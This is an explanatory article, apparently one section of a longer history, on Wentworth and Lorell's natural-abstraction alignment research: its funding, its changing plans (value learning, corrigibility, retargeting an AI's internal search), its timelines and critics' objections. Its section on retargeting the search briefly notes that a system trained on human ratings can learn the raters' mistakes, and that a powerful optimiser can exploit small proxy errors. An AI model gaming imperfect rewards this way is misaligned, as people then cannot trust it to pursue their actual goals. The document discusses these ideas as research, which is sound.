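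This addresses a problem Wentworth had met with the Lightcone Theorem and again with rooms full of objects, where the mathematics gave many abstractions together without separating them. Eisenstat's theory also has a convergence result: if two agents' models are both close enough to perfect condensations of the same variables, their latents correspond. Like the translation theorem, this result takes the variables as given, so two agents who divide the world into different variables can still end up with different concepts.

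## How the people, the funding and the aims changed

Two people produced most of the theory of natural latents. One of them, Wentworth, had started alone on a $30,000 grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, which funds work on humanity's long-term prospects. The fund paid him on 22 November 2019, two weeks before the first post of *Abstraction 2020*. The grant's stated purpose was to build a theory of abstraction for embedded agency, using real-world systems to get quick feedback. Oliver Habryka (2019), explaining the decision for the fund, cited strong references from alignment researchers and the response to Wentworth's posts on the AI Alignment Forum. Wentworth had also attended a summer programme at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where his proposed research directions excited other researchers.

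The Long-Term Future Fund paid another $35,000 on 2 April 2021, four days before Wentworth announced his project to test the natural abstraction hypothesis. The fund's *May 2021* (2021) report lists the grant's purpose as developing tools for that project. Four of the six fund managers gave the application the highest possible score, one gave a lower score and one did not score it. The managers justified the grant mainly by the quality and influence of Wentworth's earlier work.

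In 2025 Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, planned to give far more. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists the grants he settled on after twelve evaluators compared the applications. They include $258,000 for research led by Wentworth and $230,000 for research led by Lorell, both through Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs LessWrong. The fund had awarded $330,000 of this before the evaluators finished. Wentworth's grants in 2019 and 2021 paid for a particular project, but the 2025 money is for general support, so he and Lorell can work on whatever they think best.

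Nate Soares, who had reviewed the agenda harshly in 2023, was one of the six evaluators on the round's main panel. That panel recommended $108,000 for Wentworth and $80,000 for Lorell, although the published figures don't show what each evaluator wanted. Tallinn also planned to give $593,000, more than Wentworth and Lorell were to receive together, to a research programme named after Eisenstat, who wrote *Condensation*.

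### Working as a pair

Lorell was Wentworth's day-to-day research partner by December 2023, when they introduced natural latents. According to Wentworth's *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), they spent most of their time talking through how the mathematics would apply to test cases. When an idea looked workable, they wrote a small program to try it, which usually took days.

One set of test cases simulates a moving rigid object in four ways. The program might represent the object as connected particles, or as a grid of cells that light up wherever the object is. In two harder versions, the program sometimes replaces the particles with new ones, or the cells move. A good definition of an object should presumably apply to the same object in all four. This is easiest with the original particles, because each one always belongs to the object. In the grid, a cell belongs to the object only while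 the object is passing through it, which also makes gliders in the Game of Life difficult.

At the end of 2024 Wentworth estimated, without measuring it, that working with Lorell had made him about three times as productive. They produced a lot that year, even though the image editor took several months. Besides the work on natural latents, they published a simple coherence theorem and a model of agents that resolved Wentworth's most pressing confusions about what kind of thing human values are. He thought they had achieved far more than he would have expected in 2020 from himself and one other person.

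Wentworth also tried to bring more people into the field, and spent much of 2022 training new alignment researchers, mostly through the mentoring programme MATS. He believed that nearly everyone starts with the same few bad ideas, and that his version of the programme got participants past them at least three years sooner. He did not compare them with similar people who had not taken part. By the end of the year he hoped to hand most of the training to others. He had also accepted almost every conference or workshop invitation in the first half of the year, which he later considered a mistake.

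Some independent researchers also took up the subject, including Thane Ruthenis and members of Dovetail, a small group that studies the foundations of agency. Outsiders checked the proofs, and two of them, Gillen and Harwood, found the error in the resampling theorem. But at the end of 2024 the core team was still only Wentworth and Lorell.

### From a hypothesis to a bottleneck

In April 2021 Wentworth wanted to find out whether the natural abstraction hypothesis was true. By the end of that year, in *The Plan*, he gave another reason for the work: many other problems in alignment depended on it. For example, to find out whether a trained network contains an agent with goals of its own, researchers need a reliable way to decide which parts of the network count as one thing.

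His goal at the time was "ambitious value learning", an AI system that correctly learns human values and acts on them. He planned to clear up the basic confusions about agency before building the system. His median estimate was that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, was only 10 to 15 years away, but he gave the plan a better than even chance of working in time.

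This optimism depended on progress speeding up. Wentworth expected alignment researchers to go from not knowing which questions to ask to having a general roadmap and a set of tools within about five years. He compared this to going from medieval castles to skyscrapers, which takes studying metals and testing beams rather than building taller stone towers.

Wentworth blamed the slow progress of earlier theory on the choice of questions. MIRI had mostly asked how to build an AI system with certain desirable properties, while he wanted to understand agents in general. For example, MIRI's work on agents that copy themselves used systems of logic that prove things about their successors. Wentworth saw self-copying as a starting point for a theory of evolution, since copies with small errors are mutants. Such a theory would be easier to check because biologists have plenty of data on mutants.

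He also planned to change course if AGI seemed 18 to 24 months away, and put something together from whatever he understood by then. Even with two years left, he expected to spend the first few months making his algorithms for extracting abstractions more efficient before applying them to neural networks.

Calling abstraction a bottleneck gave a reason to work on it that didn't depend on experiments confirming a hypothesis. Wentworth defends this way of choosing problems in *Plans Are Predictions, Not Optimization Targets*. He treats a plan as his best guess about how things will go, and works on problems that would slow down many different plans. For example, someone who wanted to build a solid-state amplifier in 1940 could not have known which design would succeed, but any design would have required quick prototypes and ways to see the electric fields inside them.

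As evidence that abstraction is such a bottleneck, Wentworth pointed out that two other alignment theorists, Paul Christiano and Scott Garrabrant, had recently arrived at much the same problem from different directions. This is some evidence, but the three discoveries were probably not independent, since Wentworth had discussed the subject with Garrabrant in person and Garrabrant had published little on it.

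During 2022 Wentworth became more interested in corrigibility as a goal, which roughly means that an AI system lets people correct it. He had doubted that this was a single coherent concept, but a conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field, changed his mind about its importance. If people want their AI systems to be corrigible, a system that learns human values has to learn corrigibility too, so the mathematical problem can't be avoided. Wentworth decided that the right goal depends on which candidate goals an AI system can naturally express in its own internal concepts, and that researchers would have to look at those concepts to find out. His daily work did not change, because every candidate goal required an account of those concepts.

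A commenter suggested a different goal, "do what I mean". Someone giving an order compresses a goal from their model of the world into a few words, and the AI system has to expand those words into a goal in its own model. If it expands them the way the speaker intended, alignment is mostly a problem of translation. Wentworth largely agreed, though he wasn't sure how safe such a system would be. The translation theorem of 2025 addresses an idealised version of the same problem.

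Another commenter doubted that natural concepts are precise enough for safety. An AI system might have a good concept of a tree, but something important could depend on whether a palm counts as one. Wentworth answered, much as he had about whales and fish, that a concept has no sharp boundary to get wrong. The commenter replied that actions create boundaries anyway, because the system has to do one thing or another, and that slightly different training data could put a palm on the other side. This seems right, so a natural concept may still be too vague to serve as a goal.

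### Retargeting the search

By the end of 2023 the plan was to "retarget the search". This plan assumed that a capable AI system contains a planning process that can work towards many goals. Researchers would find this process inside the trained system and give it a new goal, written in the system's internal concepts.

To do this, they would have to know which parts of the network represent concepts. In *The Plan − 2023 Version*, Wentworth argues that researchers usually pick something easy to measure, such as a neuron or a direction in activation space, and then find that it responds to several unrelated things, which he takes as a sign that they picked the wrong unit. He compares them to a manager who divides up a project before anyone understands it. One team looks after a pile of rocks while another tests widgets with a machine that shakes the whole building, and nobody notices the conflict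 because the teams only check with each other about office space.

A common objection is that the world is too complicated for any set of units to be clean. Wentworth used to believe this himself. He now thinks that approximate concepts are good enough, provided they stay approximately right in every situation. Suppose that a score V is always within ε of what someone really wants, U. If an AI system picks the option x with the highest score, then for any other option y,

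U(x) ≥ V(x) − ε ≥ V(y) − ε ≥ U(y) − 2ε

so x is at most 2ε worse than the best option available. The danger comes from scores that are accurate only in familiar situations. In Wentworth's example, Soviet planners judge a factory by the number of nails it makes, and it responds by making huge numbers of useless thumbtacks.

The argument is sound, but natural latents don't provide the guarantee it needs. Their errors are averages over an observer's probabilities, so a latent can have a tiny average error and still be badly wrong in rare situations, which a powerful optimiser might create.

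Wentworth also explained why the natural abstraction hypothesis would not be enough by itself. If it is true, AI systems will probably have human-like concepts. He expected that they would, but he gave about a 10% chance that rewarding good behaviour would be enough to point a system at the right concepts. Human raters make systematic mistakes, and a system that learns to predict their ratings perfectly will learn the mistakes as well.

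Wentworth was also sceptical about handing alignment research over to AI. He compared the people directing the AI to a client in a comedy sketch who asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some of them in green ink. A better expert would hardly help, because the client doesn't understand the problem. Wentworth expected people's understanding to limit what they could get from AI systems in the same way.

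### Less help and less time

In 2022 Wentworth was slightly more optimistic than the year before. He thought his work was on schedule, and he gave a 40% chance that within one or two years the field would converge on decoding the internal language of neural networks. In a comment that year, he argued that a real plan can include only what the planner can do alone and what other people will predictably do anyway. He thought the field might well converge anyway, so he did not think he was relying on wishful thinking.

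By the end of 2024 he had largely given up on it. He expected to do more of the work with Lorell and to rely on fewer people for narrower projects. He put the chance of a good outcome below 50%. In 2021 he had given better than even odds to his own plan alone, so his confidence had clearly fallen.

Earlier in 2024, Wentworth and Lorell had estimated that they would need to be three to four times as productive to feel basically on track. Wentworth thought such an increase was plausible, especially if experiments began to give them regular feedback. The image editor was supposed to provide that feedback but had just failed to do so.

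Wentworth was also unsure how much time was left. OpenAI had recently introduced o1 and o3, models that reason at length before they answer. He asked whether such models would reach "criticality", the point where they could improve themselves without human help in more than narrow ways. His median guess was that they would not, and that the excitement about them was very overblown. In that case, he expected about ten more years, and probably an "AI winter", a collapse in interest and funding, within a year or so. If he was wrong, he expected criticality in two to three years.

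No AI winter came. As of December 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI also writes most of the leading laboratories' code and does a growing share of their research. The excitement was clearly not overblown, though this progress is not necessarily criticality in Wentworth's sense. By his shorter estimate, criticality would come between the end of 2026 and the end of 2027.

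Under the rule Wentworth set in 2021 and repeated in 2023, that is close enough to change course. But in *The Plan − 2025 Update*, he planned to stay with theory until "very late in the game". He accepted that AI would have to do some of the work if time was short, but that people would still need to understand enough to tell real progress from "slop".

Lorell's machine-written proof of August 2026 gives this view mixed support. Lean had checked the proof, so nobody had to understand it to know that it was correct. But people had spent years working out which statement was worth proving, and they still lacked the explanation they wanted. The parts of alignment that nobody can yet state as a theorem will be harder to check.

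| End of year | Goal for the AI system | Wentworth's view of progress | Time he expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Learn human values and act on them | Better than even odds that the plan works in time | Median of 10 to 15 years to AGI |
| 2022 | Whichever goal its internal concepts can naturally express | On schedule, perhaps slightly ahead | A 20–30% chance of about 5 years, otherwise probably longer |
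| 2023 | A good goal found among its internal concepts | Natural latents handle finite systems and approximation | No estimate; he would change course at 18 to 24 months |
| 2024 | As in 2023 | Three to four times too slow, and less help expected from the field | Either 2 to 3 years or about 10 |
| 2025 | As in 2023 | One rigorous result on the central problem, with the next still to find | No estimate |

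### The search for the next result

By December 2025 Wentworth and Lorell had turned most of their attention away from natural latents, although they had published a paper on the subject that September. Wentworth thought natural latents were arguably the only rigorous "foothold" on the problem of abstraction so far. He described the search for the next foothold as "wide open, very exploratory".

Wentworth and Lorell were exploring two approaches. The first was to start from physical systems and ask what makes certain summaries suit them. In a gas, for example, chaos makes energy a suitable summary. The second was to train neural networks on data from the physical world and look for general laws about how patterns end up inside them. Ideally, researchers could use those laws to find *how* a network stores a pattern without knowing *what* the pattern is, and then read natural abstractions out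 of trained networks. Wentworth had described both approaches in 2023 but mostly left the second to other people. By 2025 he and Lorell were working on it themselves.

Work on physical systems had gone a little beyond the basic definition. The earlier theorems tended to put every abstraction in a system into one large variable. Wentworth reports that natural latents can, to some extent, be used to split that variable up, by looking for components that are natural over different parts of the system. In a circuit, for example, the voltage of a wire can be estimated from many places along that wire, but not usually from an unrelated component across the board, so each wire would get its own variable.

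Four problems remained on his list for physical systems:

- **Diagrams.** Circuit diagrams, flow charts and most other technical drawings consist of boxes joined by lines, which mathematicians call string diagrams. Wentworth wants to know why this format is so common, and whether it can describe every natural abstraction.
- **Representation.** A natural latent determines which information to keep but says little about how to write it down.
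- **Laws.** The theory might pick out voltage, current and resistance as the right variables for a circuit, but it would not explain why V = IR.
- **Sampling.** Nobody knows how to generate a realistic detailed state efficiently from a high-level summary.

The representation problem matters most for retargeting the search, because someone has to recognise a concept before they can use it as a goal. It is also the encoding problem that the 2023 reviewers raised.

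A commenter suggested that people use these diagrams because they can't keep track of many causes at once. Methanol freezes at −98°C, and nobody draws a diagram to explain why it isn't −96°C, because the drawing would need a huge number of arrows and no one would understand it. Chemists run a simulation instead, and textbooks explain the simulation program, which fits into boxes and arrows. If this is right, the format may reflect the limits of human memory more than the structure of the world. Another commenter thought a textbook could probably explain why methanol freezes at −98°C and not −108°C, so the difficulty may depend on the precision required. A third suggested that string diagrams are the simplest way to show both how information travels through time and which things are separate in space, which would make them natural for any mind that reasons about causes.

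The work on neural networks was at an earlier stage. Wentworth expected to need something like singular learning theory, which studies learning systems where many parameter settings give the same behaviour. Roughly, it predicts that learners favour solutions that take up more of the space of possible parameters.

One commenter objected that the standard theory describes a learner that considers every possible setting, whereas real networks improve by small steps from wherever they start. Suppose a hundred switches are set at random, and a lamp is on whenever an odd number of a secret twenty are up. A learner that has identified nineteen of the twenty still predicts the lamp no better than chance. Its predictions don't improve until it finds the last switch, so small steps can't lead it to the answer.

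The commenter concluded that what a network learns depends on whether it can learn the solution in pieces. If each extra part doubles the length of the search, a solution with a thousand parts that must all be right at once takes about 10³⁰¹ steps. If the network can learn the same solution in twenty chunks of fifty parts, it takes about 2 × 10¹⁶. The commenter had not worked this out rigorously, but the distinction matters for the natural abstraction hypothesis because a concept could summarize the world extremely well and no network trained this way would ever find it.

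Wentworth's other main tool was the commutative diagram, in which two routes lead to the same result. For example, someone could simulate every molecule in a gas and then measure its temperature, or measure the temperature first and then apply a gas law. If the law is right, the answers agree. Wentworth reported that applying such diagrams to neural networks gave some surprising approximate solutions, including sparse activations, where only a few of a network's units are active at once. But he said neither tool addressed the central question of how a network represents the structure of its environment.

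### A charge of slow progress

A reader of the 2025 post argued that the agenda was not making much progress compared with how close Wentworth had seemed to think it was. The reader also compared his method to that of Aristotle's followers, whom Francis Bacon had criticised for jumping from a few examples straight to a general theory. The reader thought the result was probably too simple and "basically useless". For example, a particular rigid object and a general category such as "tree" both counted as natural latents, though they seemed importantly different. The reader recommended studying individual words in detail and generalising slowly.

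Wentworth's own schedule supports the charge of slowness. In 2021 he privately expected to settle the core concepts in about three years, but after four he was still looking for the next one. Lorell's proof of August 2026 was a real advance, but on an old question about natural latents rather than one from the 2025 list. The complaint about method is harder to judge. Wentworth and Lorell do work from examples, but most of those they have published are gases, coins, dice and simple objects, which suit the mathematics unusually well. On the other hand, a detailed study of words would start from human concepts, so it could not show whether other minds would share them.

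A second commenter was harsher, guessing that at least 10,000 people in history had added as much to the understanding of concepts as Wentworth and Lorell, and that most of the work was still to come. They compared looking for a formula for good concepts to looking for a formula for a strong economy. The first reader thought this went too far and ranked Wentworth third among philosophers of alignment, though mostly for his other work. The second commenter agreed that Wentworth understood alignment very well and said they could be persuaded that the number was closer to 1,000, but hardly 100.

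The same commenter also doubted that anyone could retarget the search, because a mind's values are spread across its habits, principles and feelings. Another commenter replied that people can easily imagine having different goals, and that their plans for those goals are not much worse than their usual ones. This suggests that the ability to plan is largely separate from the goals it serves, at least for short periods.

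The commenter accepted that this could hold over about ten minutes, but not over a lifetime. They imagined editing the brain of someone alone on an island so that the person would work on one hard problem in number theory for fifty years. Eventually, the person would wonder why they were doing it. An editor could try to remove that thought, but a good mathematician has to keep asking which questions are worth pursuing, and it may be impossible to remove the doubt without also removing that habit. After several hours of looking for a solution, the commenter was a little more hopeful about well-defined research problems, but not about giving an AI system human values.
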